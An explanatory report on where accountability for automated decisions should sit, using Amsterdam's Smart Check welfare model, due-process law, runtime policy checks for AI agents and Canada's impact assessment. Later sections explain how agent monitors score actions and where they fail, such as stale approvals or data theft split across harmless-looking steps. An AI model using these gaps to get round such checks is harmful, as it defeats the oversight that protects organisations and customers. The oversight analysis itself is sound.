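# Where accountability for automated decisions should be fixed: in design and training, at release, or at the moment of decision

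## The stages of an automated decision and the people who control them

An automated decision is one that a computer system makes alone, or that a person makes based largely on the system's output. Banks use such systems to score loan applicants, and welfare agencies use them to flag claims that may contain errors or fraud. Many people shape each decision, most of them long before it is made. One person chooses what the system should predict, another buys it, and a manager decides how many staff will check its output. When a decision goes wrong, it can be hard to tell which of these people could have prevented it, and harder to say who should answer for it.

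Automated screening for welfare fraud is a useful example because it is common and journalists have documented it well. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a machine-learning model that selects benefit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. The department says its staff will still decide every case. Amsterdam began designing its own system, Smart Check, in 2019, tried it on live applications in 2023 and then dropped it. The city let reporters examine the model and its results. The example that follows is invented, but most of its stages have a real counterpart in Smart Check.

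### One claim, from objective to appeal

Suppose a welfare agency handles 10,000 claims a month and wants software to find the fraudulent ones. One claimant, Ana, has a part-time job, and her employer's payroll system reports her wages twice by mistake. Her claim is correct, but the agency's records show double her real income.

The agency's leadership must decide what the software should predict. If the aim is to detect fraud, they have to choose a stand-in, such as overpayments, court findings or the notes of past investigators, because no database reliably records fraud itself. Amsterdam chose "investigation worthiness", and the city conceded that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, asks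 in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) why it does not look instead for people who are entitled to assistance but never apply. Leadership could order a system with that objective, but a caseworker could not.

Next, a supplier's engineers choose the input variables, clean the agency's old case files and train the model so that its scores match past outcomes. One engineer notices that some wages appear twice and, with a deadline close, leaves them in. Smart Check was trained on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports found that more than half of its training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only around 7 percent of the people they screened. The city also had to choose a definition of fairness. It decided to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flags, but improving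 that measure made other fairness measures worse.

The purchase contract determines whether the agency may later see the system's variables and scores, retrain it, or end the arrangement. European law calls the two sides the provider and the deployer, terms that *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) adopts for general use. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it, while the deployer uses it under its own authority. Each has its own legal duties. Amsterdam built Smart Check in house and so was both. Where the two are separate, the deployer can lose the ability to see how its own programme is working if the provider keeps the reasoning behind the flags to itself. Jordan Burris of the identity-verification company Socure raised this risk in MeriTalk's *CMS and Student Aid Officials Detail Efforts to Stop Fraud Before Payment*.

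Managers then set staffing and targets. Ana's agency gives five caseworkers a combined 300 hours a month to check flags, and the finance ministry wants overpayments down by a fifth. Pressure to reduce errors often comes from outside the agency. US states face federal penalties if their food-benefit programmes make too many payment errors, and they are spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems to catch those errors, according to Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026).

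Release approval is the decision to allow the system into use. In the example, the agency's director signs, on the advice of a data protection officer. In Amsterdam, the city's data protection officer, a personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved Smart Check. The Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, had persuaded the designers to drop some variables, including age. In March 2022 it asked the city to stop the project altogether, but it had no power to force the city to do so. The elected city council heard of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start.

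An operations manager now sets the threshold, the score above which the system flags a claim. At 0.7 the agency gets 400 flags a month, which leaves 45 minutes for each. The manager, mindful of the target, lowers it to 0.6. Flags rise to 900 and the time for each falls to 20 minutes. (Smart Check's threshold was 0.56, and Lighthouse Reports suspects that this was too low.)

Ana scores 0.64. A caseworker opens her file, sees the score and the recorded income, and can clear the flag, confirm it or ask for payslips. A phone call to the employer would settle the matter, but the caseworker confirms the flag and the payment stops. *Researchworthiness*, in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, describes a more elaborate procedure for Smart Check, in which one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third, from a different department,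 made the final decision. Ana appeals, and five months later a tribunal reads her payslips and orders the agency to pay what it owes her. The tribunal has no power over the model, which will flag the next claimant whose employer makes the same mistake.

### Authority, accountability, responsibility and liability

Everyone in this story except Ana has some authority, the recognised power to permit, change or stop a decision or a system. Authority is usable when its holder has the information, time, skill, permission and means to exercise it. If a caseworker must write a justification and talk to a supervisor every time they clear a flag, their power to clear flags may exist mainly on paper. In *The Authority Resolution Framework*, Shariff (2026) proposes a score for the gap between an organisation's documented authority and its actual practice, but he has not yet tested it.

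Accountability is a different thing, and the definition used here comes from the Dutch scholar of public administration Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He treats it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a minister and a parliament or a doctor and a disciplinary tribunal. It has three elements:

- **Information:** the actor must explain and justify his or her conduct to the forum.
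- **Debate:** the forum can put questions and pass judgement.
- **Consequences:** the actor may suffer, or benefit, as a result. The possibility is enough; the forum need not punish anyone.

This definition is deliberately narrow. Transparency alone does not meet it, so an agency that publishes its model's variables on a website, where nobody in particular has the standing to question them, has only supplied information. Control is broader than accountability, since the manager who lowers the threshold directs the caseworkers' work without anyone having to explain anything. Accountability concerns past conduct, although people who expect questions adjust beforehand. Rutger Groot Wassink, the Amsterdam official who ended the Smart Check pilot in November 2023, later told the council that he would have found a biased algorithm very difficult to justify.

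The three elements can be present for one actor and missing for another. Ana's agency director appears before a parliamentary committee that can question him and press for his removal. The supplier reports to the agency under its contract but owes Ana no explanation. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) finds a similar gap in American criminal sentencing, where trade secrecy hides how a widely studied risk-scoring tool works and no structured forum requires the developer to justify its errors.

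Bovens calls the difficulty of identifying the right actor "the problem of many hands". A forum can hold the organisation to account as a body, or its head on behalf of everyone below. It can also hold every member answerable for the whole, which Bovens thinks is rarely fair, or judge each person by their own contribution. He finds this last approach the most morally adequate. Holding the organisation to account has a practical advantage, because the forum does not have to work out who did what.

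Moral responsibility is the blame or credit a person deserves, given what they knew and could have done. Legal liability is an obligation under law to compensate someone or bear a penalty, and an organisation itself can hold it. In Ana's case, all four fall on different parties. The caseworker had authority over her payment, and the director has to account for it to parliament. The engineer who saw the duplicate wages and left them in arguably deserves the most blame. If a court awards Ana damages, the agency pays, unless its contract requires the supplier to do so.

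### Binding time

*Defining AI-Native Systems*, by the computer scientist Cheng Tan (2026), provides terms for describing the order of these choices. The paper is about software that rewrites its own code, so the terms need some adapting. A decision's binding time is when its outcome becomes fixed. One decision dominates a later one if it determines the later one's options, information or criterion. Choosing to predict "investigation worthiness" settles what Ana's score means and what question the caseworker is answering, though it leaves the outcome of her case open.

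Tan also separates the execution of a decision from what he calls revision authority, the power to change whatever makes the decision. A model that chooses which data to discard from a computer's memory executes each choice but cannot change the rules behind it. Similarly, the caseworker has authority to decide Ana's case but not to change the data, model or threshold that sent it for review. Courts can also have the power to decide a case without the power to change the policy behind it. In 1984 Albine Grumböck, a divorced mother of three in the Netherlands, learned that a neighbour who worked at the local welfare office had been secretly recording a male friend's visits, and the office cut her benefits. According to the Pulitzer Center, she sued and won, but Dutch policy continued to give investigators wide powers.

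For the invented agency, the choices line up as follows.

| Choice | When it becomes fixed | Who can reopen it | What reopening takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to predict | When the agency writes its specification | The agency's leadership | New labels, a new model, fresh approval |
| Data and training | When training ends | The supplier, if the contract provides for it | Months of retraining and tests |
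| Contract | At signature | Both parties together | Renegotiation or a new tender |
| Staffing and targets | With the annual budget | Management and the finance ministry | The next budget round |
| Release approval | When the director signs | The director | An order to suspend, and staff to do the work by hand |
| Threshold | When the manager saves the setting | The operations manager | Minutes |
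| Stopped payment | When the money fails to arrive | The agency or the tribunal, for Ana only | An appeal lasting months |

Design determines some of these positions. Tan points out that a number in a settings file is easy to change, while changing the same number written into the program requires new code. If the supplier had built the threshold into its software, the operations manager could not change it. The analogy with computer systems fails, though, when it comes to the stakes of each decision. In Tan's scheme, the frequent decisions at the end of the chain each have tiny stakes, but Ana's rent depends on one of them, and a later repayment does not undo five months of living on her part-time wages alone.

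### In the loop and on the loop

In this report, decision time is the interval between a system's output and the moment it takes effect, and a reviewer is the person assigned to check individual outputs during that interval. Baum and Laux distinguish two kinds of reviewer by their causal role. A human in the loop must contribute before the process can produce a decision. A human on the loop can stop or alter a process that otherwise runs by default. Ana's payment continues until a caseworker confirms the flag, so the caseworker is in the loop. If the agency changed the software so that payments stopped after 48 hours unless a caseworker objected, the same employee would be on the loop. The definition doesn't depend on how well reviewers do the job, so a caseworker who confirms flags inattentively is still in the loop.

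People can also oversee automated decisions without reviewing each case. A supervisor might read the logs every Friday and correct the next week's settings, or set a rule in advance that payments to a household with children cannot stop without an interview. Baum and Laux count both as forms of being on the loop, provided that someone can revisit the rule while the system is in service; otherwise, the choice is part of the design. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a person who sets objectives and reviews aggregate results as "over the loop". Such a person can oversee a large volume of decisions but detects harm to individuals late.

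Reviewers of either kind are subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have prompted doubt. Ana's caseworker shows this bias if he or she follows the score of 0.64 despite a letter from Ana's employer in the file. If there is no such letter and the caseworker has no time to ask for one, the problem is a lack of information, which calls for a different remedy. Amsterdam wrote work instructions to prevent excessive trust in its Smart Check model and trained employees to use the model's output.

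### Three accounts, and the evidence that bears on them

The decision-time account gives authority, and accountability for its use, to whoever can still stop an output before it takes effect. *LERA* (2026) requires a judgement before execution and does not let the system skip it. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) likewise makes governance a condition of execution.

Under the release-approval account, the firm or regulator that permits a system to go into use has the decisive authority and answers for permitting it. Rost's strongest example is the US Food and Drug Administration, which reviews medical devices containing AI before they are sold and can recall them afterwards.

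According to the upstream account, authority and accountability belong with the people who decide the objective, data, training, interface, procurement, staffing and targets, because these choices determine whether anyone can use authority later (the precondition argument). AI agents are systems that use software tools to carry out a series of actions, often without approval of each one. Shariff makes the related argument that, with these systems, leverage moves to whoever controls the agent's objective and permissions.

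Experiments and agency records both bear on the choice between them. In an experiment, researchers can deliberately show reviewers wrong recommendations and measure how often they accept them, but the volunteers have no caseload or supervisor. Records from working agencies reflect real caseloads but usually lack a comparison. IBTimes UK reports that, according to a research group called the Administrative Fairness Lab, only 21 percent of Universal Credit reviews find a payment error. That figure alone cannot show whether case selection, the benefit rules or the reviewers account for the other 79 percent.

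Smart Check is better documented than most systems, but its record still has gaps. Before release, the city corrected the model's bias against applicants of foreign nationality. In the live pilot, on nearly 1,600 applications, the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' own screening, which left nothing to compare it with, whereas the Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing the same applications. When the city reran parts of its analysis, it could not fully reproduce its earlier results. Tests before release also have a more general limit. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts says that you can only really establish discrimination once it has occurred.

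Inquiries and court cases reconstruct events in detail, but they begin with a failure, so they rarely cover errors that somebody caught in time. Statutes record only who is supposed to do what, and audits cover only what the auditor can access. Comparisons of whole regimes are also limited. Rost rates six of them and warns that six cases, judged by one analyst, can suggest patterns but cannot establish causes. Measurement cannot settle part of the dispute. Proof that Ana's caseworker could not have spotted the duplicate wages would be a good reason not to blame the caseworker, but it would not establish whether the engineer, the director or the finance ministry should be held accountable instead.

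## The argument for authority at the moment of decision

The argument for placing authority at the moment of decision starts from the fact that the person deciding a case can learn things about it that the system's builders could not. The engineer who left duplicate wages in the training data knew that such errors happened but could not know that one would happen to Ana. Her caseworker was the first person in the chain who could have found out. Defenders of this view add that an official who rules against someone owes that person a hearing, and that it is usually better to stop a wrong decision than to repair it. In 2026 several papers applied similar reasoning to AI agents, proposing software that checks each action against written rules before the action takes effect.

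### Facts that arrive with the case

The American law professor Danielle Citron, in *Technological Due Process* (2008), draws on the difference between rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, settles the outcome in advance for a given set of facts. A standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, leaves someone to weigh the facts once they are known. Software applies rules, so an agency that automates a decision has chosen to govern it by rules, even if nobody debated the choice.

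Citron accepts automation for some decisions, because rules treat like cases alike and keep officials from favouring people they find appealing. She would automate where consistency matters more than discretion, and where human prejudice is a greater danger than automation bias. She would not automate a decision in which people may plead circumstances that software cannot anticipate, or one where the law says that an official "may" act. On this test, software can calculate Ana's benefit from an agreed income. It is harder for software to establish whether the recorded income is hers, because her employer has that information and the file does not.

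Conditions can also change after a system has been designed, trained and released. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trading agent evaluated under certain assumptions about market volatility and liquidity. A severe disruption can make those assumptions false even though the agent's model, tools and credentials have not changed. Unlike the original evaluation, a check at the time of each order can take the disruption into account.

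### A decision-maker who can respond to reasons

An official can have the right facts and still treat someone unfairly by giving them no chance to answer. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an agency must hold a hearing before it ends a person's welfare payments. The agency must give timely notice of its reasons, and the recipient must be able to confront adverse witnesses and argue in person before whoever decides. The hearing can be much simpler than a trial, but it needs someone who can change the outcome and who listens before the decision is final.

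Citron found that by 2008 automated benefit systems were undermining these protections. Two, CalWIN and TIERS, had ended people's benefits without warning. Colorado's system kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step, so claimants could not tell what they had to dispute. Citron also expected hearing officers to presume that the computer was right. The law does not disqualify an officer for this automation bias, as it would for a personal connection with the parties. She proposed that systems record the facts and rules behind every intermediate decision, that agencies teach hearing officers that computers make mistakes, and that officers who rely on a computer's finding explain why in detail.

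Later writers discuss much of this as contestability, the ability to challenge a decision effectively. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes information enough to trigger a review from information enough to overturn the decision. Ana might get a review by pointing to two identical wage entries for one month, but she would need her payslips to win. A description of how the model weighs income might get her neither a review nor a reversal. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that explanations alone do not satisfy the European right to contest an automated decision. It also questions whether an organisation that cannot properly support a challenge should automate the decision at all.

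A right to contest does not by itself require authority at decision time, because people contest decisions already made. Ana's tribunal did respond to her payslips, but five months late. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, want an individual right to contest in addition to rules that govern whole systems in advance. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems*, point out that individual challenges can also expose systemic errors. A later appeal could serve both purposes. To show that the hearing must come first, the argument needs a further premise about what happens to people while they wait.

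### Stopping a decision or repairing it

The Court's opinion in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, reproduced by Constitutional Law Reporter (2015), supplies that premise. The Court reasons that a recipient whose aid stops during a dispute may lose the means to live while waiting. Having to find money for daily needs also makes it harder to fight the agency, so the delay weakens the remedy.

Some losses do not justify a hearing in advance. Citron discusses *Parratt v. Taylor*, in which prison guards negligently lost materials that a prisoner had ordered by mail. The Supreme Court accepted a later claim for damages as sufficient, because a state cannot hold a hearing before an accident it cannot foresee. In *Zinermon v. Burch*, a mental hospital admitted a man as a voluntary patient when its staff knew or should have known that he could not make an informed decision. The Court concluded that the state should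 have held a hearing first. Citron thinks software errors resemble the hospital case, because officials can reasonably expect flaws even if they do not know which claimant a flaw will affect.

Under the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, American courts weigh the person's interest and the likely gain in accuracy from a hearing against the government's interests, including the expense. Citron argues that courts go wrong when they apply this test to software one case at a time. Suppose an expert would charge 40,000 dollars to trace Ana's flag to the duplicate wages, and Ana has lost 3,000. If the same flaw would cost another 200 claimants 3,000 dollars each, correcting it would save them 600,000 at almost no extra cost. This strengthens the case for hearings, though most of the benefit comes from changing the program, which Ana's tribunal had no power to do.

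### Checking an agent's actions before they happen

An AI agent may take dozens of actions for a single customer, and each can look harmless. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a database and then emails someone outside the company. Each step is ordinary alone, but together they may leak confidential data. The same agent can also take different steps each time it does the same task, so there is no single behaviour to verify before release. The paper recommends evaluating each proposed action in light of everything the agent has done so far.

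They write a policy as a function:

$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \rightarrow [0,1]$$

Here *j* is the number of the policy, and the function has four inputs:

- *A* is the agent's identity, with registered details such as its purpose, owner and risk class.
- *P<sub>i</sub>* is the path, the list of steps the agent has completed up to step *i*, with their inputs and outputs.
- *s*\* is the action it proposes to take next. This includes the action's type and input data, but not its result, because nothing has happened yet.
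- *Σ* is a record that all the organisation's agents share, for example of which agents have read which kinds of data.

The output is the probability that the action would violate policy *j*. The same inputs must always give the same output, so that an auditor can later reproduce the decision.

An organisation will have many policies, and the software combines their scores:

$$v_i = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \pi_j)$$

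If one policy returns 0.2 and another 0.1, the combined score is 1 − (0.8 × 0.9), or 0.28. Depending on this score, the software lets the action proceed, pauses it (to ask a person, for instance) or blocks it and ends the task. The organisation chooses the cut-offs. The stated aim is to complete as much useful work as possible while keeping expected violations within a fixed limit, since blocking everything would eliminate violations but leave the agents doing no useful work.

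The combined score is a true probability only if the policies fail independently. Two policies that respond to the same feature of an action count it twice. Twenty policies that each return 0.05 produce a combined score of 0.64, and Kaptein and colleagues recognise that many low scores can together block an action that no single policy would have blocked. They also say that current scores mostly measure how serious a concern is, because nobody yet has enough labelled data to turn them into probabilities. Their paper reports no experiment, and two of its three authors work at Kyvvu, a company that builds a product of this kind.

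An ordinary access permission is a simple case of the same function. It returns 0 if the type of action is on the agent's permitted list and 1 otherwise, and it ignores the path, the input data and the shared record. A policy can also require human approval before certain actions.

The check can prevent violations only if it runs before the agent acts. The software must therefore sit between the agent and its tools and block each action until the check returns a result. Checking the logs afterwards can detect a violation, alert someone and help improve the policies, but it can't prevent an action that has already happened, such as sending an email. Sometimes organisations can only check the logs, for example when they rent an agent from a supplier that shares its logs but provides no way to intervene before the agent acts.

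### Why a permission can outlast an approval

A permission covers a kind of action over a period of time, such as issuing refunds of up to €500, while an approval covers one case, on the facts as they stood when someone reviewed it. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026) observe in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* that a refund within the agent's limit may still need a manager's decision or the customer's consent, so their system checks whether a particular action should occur as well as what the agent may access.

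An agent's permission to use a system and its authority for a particular decision rest on different grounds, so they can lapse at different times. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes an insurance agent that may approve claims below 5,000 dollars without senior review. It approves a claim for 4,800 dollars, but before the money is sent, a revised estimate raises the loss to 7,200 dollars, which requires a senior employee's approval. The decision on this claim is now invalid, though the agent still has permission to use the payment system and nobody has any reason to withdraw it. In *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), a company blocks a vendor after someone has approved payment of an invoice, and the block cancels the approval.

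An agent's authority can change even when nobody edits a policy or a case file. Shajari numbers each version of that authority. An order might be authorised under version 41 and then wait in a queue. If new evidence leads the system to tighten the agent's trading limit in the meantime, that creates version 42. The software that checks orders at the final step then rejects the old order, and the agent must seek authorisation again.

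*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term authorisation decay for the general problem that a call valid as the first step of a task may be invalid as the fiftieth. Expiry dates on credentials help only a little. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) cites an analysis by Parakhin in which the number of unauthorised operations grows with the agent's speed and the credential's lifetime. An agent that makes 50 calls a second on a one-minute credential could make up to 3,000 calls after someone withdraws its permission. If the credential instead expires after 20 calls, the agent can make at most 20, at any speed. The paper favours checking permission at each access over checking once at the start, though it warns that a refusal halfway through may force the organisation to undo part of the work.

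Bhadane and colleagues explain how such a re-check could work for approvals. When someone approves an action, the software stores every fact, rule and threshold that the decision depended on. If any of them changes, the software treats the approval as stale and evaluates the action again. Unrelated events don't affect the approval. A stale approval stays stale even if the original value returns, because the log still contains the change. The software checks once more immediately before the action goes out, and it must not let any new event enter between that check and the action. The guarantee covers only actions that pass through the software, and it assumes that relevant events reach the log in time.

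### A refund approved at step one

Suppose a retailer lets an agent issue refunds of up to €500, but requires an employee to approve anything above €200. A customer reports that a €320 coffee machine never arrived. The employee approves a refund because the courier has lost the parcel and the customer has not yet been refunded. But the customer has also complained to his bank.

| Step | What happens | Permission to issue refunds | Approval of this refund |
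|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent proposes a €320 refund and the employee approves it | Valid | Valid |
| 2 | The agent looks up the customer's card | Valid | Valid |
| 3 | The agent drafts a message to the customer | Valid | Valid |
| 4 | The bank reverses the charge and returns €320 | Valid | Lapsed |
| 5 | The agent proposes to send €320 | Valid | Lapsed |

At step five, a policy that checks the refund limit returns 0, because the €320 refund is below the €500 limit. A policy that checks whether an employee's approval appears anywhere in the path also returns 0. If these are the only two policies, the customer receives his money twice. A third policy, which compares the approval's recorded basis with the current log, returns 1. The combined score is then 1 − (1 × 1 × 0), or 1, and the software holds the payment.

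The sample approval policy in "Policies on Paths" checks only whether an approval appears in the path. The paper also suggests that software can save time by reducing the path to a few values, including a yes or no for whether approval has occurred. Doing so would discard the information that matters at step five. The general formula allows a better policy, since the bank's reversal can enter the path or the shared record, but someone would have to write that policy.

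Re-checking can also cause needless work. If the retailer corrects the price to €310, the employee has to approve the refund again even though the answer will be the same. And if the bank's notice arrives a second after the money leaves, it is too late to re-check, and the retailer has to recover the payment.

Bhadane and colleagues, who include staff of a vendor in this field, tested their design on 42 cases that they wrote themselves, with scripted events and no live agent. In 15 of them, a later event invalidated the approval. A comparison system that decided only once let all 15 actions go ahead, while their re-checking system stopped 14. In the other case, the change came after the software had validly sent the action, and the system had to compensate for the effect. These results confirm that the design works as specified, but they are little evidence of its advantage in practice, because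 the comparison system could not re-check. Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary policy check at the moment of execution could have caught many of the same changes.

### Who wrote the policy

The outcome at step five depended on the policies the retailer had in place before the customer complained. Its staff had also decided which events enter the log and where the cut-offs lie. A check of this kind runs at decision time, but people upstream have already settled almost everything about it. In the terms of Tan's paper on binding time, the check executes decisions, while revision authority stays with whoever can change the policy.

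Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge that their software cannot enforce an obligation nobody has encoded. They also acknowledge that it will keep approvals it should have cancelled if the list of facts behind an approval is incomplete, and that it will reach the same wrong result every time if a document reader records the wrong amount. Ana's doubled wages are an error of this last kind. A check before her payment stopped would have compared her recorded income with the limit and let the decision stand, because the recorded income was too high.

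Policies can also change when programmers turn them into code. Colorado's benefits system asked people who applied for food stamps whether they were beggars, a question that Citron thinks was arguably a new rule. Nobody had put it through public rulemaking. Checking each case exactly against that code would only have applied the mistake more consistently.

*Article 14 at runtime*, a 2026 discussion on a European Commission forum, takes its title from the human-oversight article of the EU's AI Act. The original post describes an agent with permission to read, export and delete data. It argues that each action may pass a safety test on its own, so only a check on the sequence of actions can reveal a theft. Remy Wehrung replies that the more basic question is why anyone granted those three permissions together. Henri Sirkkavaara, who recommends an open-source tool for such checks, answers that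 without a record of what the agent did, outsiders have to trust the deployer's account.

Wehrung seems right about authority, because the person who grants permissions has more control over the outcome than the check does. Sirkkavaara has a good point about accountability, since a forum can question that person far more effectively with a record of what followed. Neither reply restores what *Goldberg* required. Ana's caseworker could have listened to her, doubted the file and phoned her employer. Software that applies a fixed policy can consider late facts and stop an action in time, but no one can persuade it that the policy is wrong for this case.

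### More actions than people can review

If the hearing needs a person, putting one in front of every action would take many hours of review. If the retailer's agents handle 10,000 refunds a day and take five actions on each, reviewers spending 30 seconds per action would need about 417 hours a day. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a company which sends every action to a reviewer complies with the wording of an oversight rule but defeats its purpose. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, too many requests for renewed approval tire people out and lead them to grant broad permissions that the system remembers. Re-checking adds to the load. In the scripted cases of Bhadane and colleagues, it raised the number of proposed actions that went to a person from 5 to 14 out of 43.

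Part of the answer is to re-check an approval only when the facts behind it change. When the same researchers placed 10 to 20 irrelevant events after each approval, a version that re-checked after any change in the file made 74 new evaluations across five cases, while one that tracked only the relevant facts made none. This saving depends on someone having listed those facts correctly.

The more common reply is to have people decide only the actions that nobody can undo and let software handle the rest. Bhadane and colleagues have an engineer register each type of action as reversible, compensable or irreversible. A level of doubt that leads only to monitoring for a reversible action can send an irreversible one to a person. Sirkkavaara compares his version to how banks handle fraud, where software scores every transaction and people look at a small fraction. The original post adds that a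 score should come with its uncertainty, because a risk of 0.4 that might be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.85 deserves more caution than one between 0.35 and 0.45. If one refund in a hundred goes to a person, spending ten minutes on each would take the retailer about 17 hours of work a day.

This makes human review practical, and for refunds it seems a sensible division of labour. But it relies on scores that, as Kaptein and colleagues admit, nobody has yet calibrated, so a company may set the cut-off according to how many reviewers it employs. It also depends on what "reversible" means. A stopped benefit is reversible for the agency, which can pay arrears, but not for Ana. If the engineer classifies the action from the agency's point of view, software will handle cases like hers while the human reviewers work on others.

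## The argument for approval before release

Before an agency's software handles real claims, someone has to decide whether a stopped benefit counts as reversible. Under the release-approval account, whoever approves the system for use answers for such choices. The director of Ana's agency could have asked how claimants would pay their rent during an appeal, and refused to sign until the supplier and the managers had an answer.

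### One signature, many decisions

A release approval is easy to trace because a dated document names the person who gave it, so it largely avoids Bovens's problem of many hands. If a parliamentary committee wants to know why the agency adopted the software, it can call the director, who cannot plausibly say that somebody else decided.

The approver can also ask for evidence that caseworkers never see. Ana's caseworker opens one file at a time and would not discover that a model wrongly flags women more often than men, because the pattern only appears across hundreds of cases. The director can demand that comparison, and the supplier has a strong reason to provide it while the sale depends on it. Refusal also does the least damage at this point, because the agency has not yet moved its screening staff to other work and no claimant has lost money.

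Refusing to release one faulty system can prevent many bad decisions. If one in twenty of the agency's 900 monthly flags wrongly stops a payment, 540 people a year would each have to appeal separately. A mistaken refusal also affects many decisions, because an agency that turns down a good system continues with whatever errors its staff were already making, and nobody can appeal on the grounds that the system wasn't used.

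Drug licensing works in a similar way. In most countries a company may not sell a new medicine until a regulator has examined its clinical trials. The company has to produce the evidence, and the regulator decides for all future patients at once. Individual doctors could not do this, since a doctor with fifty patients on a drug has little chance of noticing that it harms one in a thousand.

But a licensed tablet keeps the same composition, and its manufacturer needs permission for any important change, whereas a supplier can update a model overnight. Drug trials can measure outcomes, such as death, that don't depend on anyone's opinion. A test of Ana's system would compare its flags with the judgements of past investigators, who may have been wrong. The software also affects claimants through an agency's staff and rules, so a good result in an office that spends 45 minutes on each flag may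 not hold in one that spends 20. (Medicine has a version of this problem, because doctors prescribe licensed drugs for purposes that no regulator has reviewed.)

Perhaps the biggest difference is that a regulator independent of the manufacturer decides whether to approve a drug. The US Food and Drug Administration has the same independence when it reviews the AI medical devices that Rost discusses. In the Canadian government and at AI laboratories, the organisation that wants the system does most of the assessing.

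### Canada's impact assessment

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to any system that federal departments use to make an administrative decision about someone, or a related assessment. It therefore covers software that only flags claims for a caseworker. Before putting such a system into production, the department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The directive makes one official responsible for this, normally the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme.

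The assessment is a questionnaire. The current guidance, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (May 2026), divides its 106 questions as follows.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Examples of what the questions cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk** | **65** | **169** | |
| Project | 10 | 22 | Reasons for automating, groups the programme serves |
| System | 9 | 17 | Capabilities, who developed it, who is accountable |
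| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether it can explain outputs, whether it learns in use |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | The type of decision |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Effects on rights, health and income, and how long they last |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Source, personal information, measures against bias |
| **Mitigation** | **41** | **77** | |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | Who was consulted, and at what stage |
| Other measures | 37 | 67 | Data quality, audit trails, recourse, privacy |

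The risk points make up the raw impact score. The tool takes 15 percent off that score only if the department earns at least 80 percent of the mitigation points. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four impact levels applies.

Suppose Ana's agency were Canadian and its software scored 96 out of 169 risk points, or 57 percent, which would put it at Level III. With 61 out of 77 mitigation points, the agency would fall just short of the 80 percent needed to lower the risk score. With 62, the risk score would drop to 81.6, or 48 percent, and the software would move to Level II. One mitigation point can therefore change how closely senior staff have to examine the system.

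Duties differ by level. The typical effects, training and approval in the table come from the directive's 2023 text. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* reports that the government amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen senior-level accountability and improve testing and monitoring, so some duties may now be stricter. The 2026 guidance keeps the four levels.

| Level | Score | Typical effects of a decision | Staff training | Who approves operation |
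|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | None | Nobody |
| II | 26–50% | Probably reversible, short-term | Documentation | Nobody |
| III | 51–75% | Hard to reverse, ongoing | Documentation and courses | Deputy head, the department's top official |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible, perpetual | Documentation, recurring courses, proof of completion | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

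Other requirements also increase with the level. Under the 2023 text, systems at the lower levels may decide without direct human involvement, but a person must make the final decision at the higher levels. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires expert review from Level II upwards. The 2023 text calls for at least one expert at Level II and at least two at Level IV. The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before the system goes into production.

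The questionnaire has some good features for someone in Ana's position. Departments must state how long an effect on the client lasts and whether it can be reversed, so her five months without full benefits should count. They answer the questionnaire when design begins and again before production, to check that the answers still match what they built. If the software is proprietary, the 2023 text requires the government to keep a right to test it and to let outside parties audit it. A department has to secure that right in the purchase contract, long before approval.

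Its weakness is that the department supplies the answers. The guidance tells officials who don't know an answer to select the option with the lowest score. This lowers the department's score on a mitigation question but makes the system look safer on a risk question. An official could also describe a sound process for checking data without opening the payroll file that contained Ana's doubled wages. The directive separately requires the responsible official to check that the data are accurate and up to date. That check might not have caught the error either, but a committee would have known afterwards whom to question about it.

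### From release gates to training gates

AI laboratories approve their own models, and during 2026 OpenAI extended its checks further back into training. Under its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

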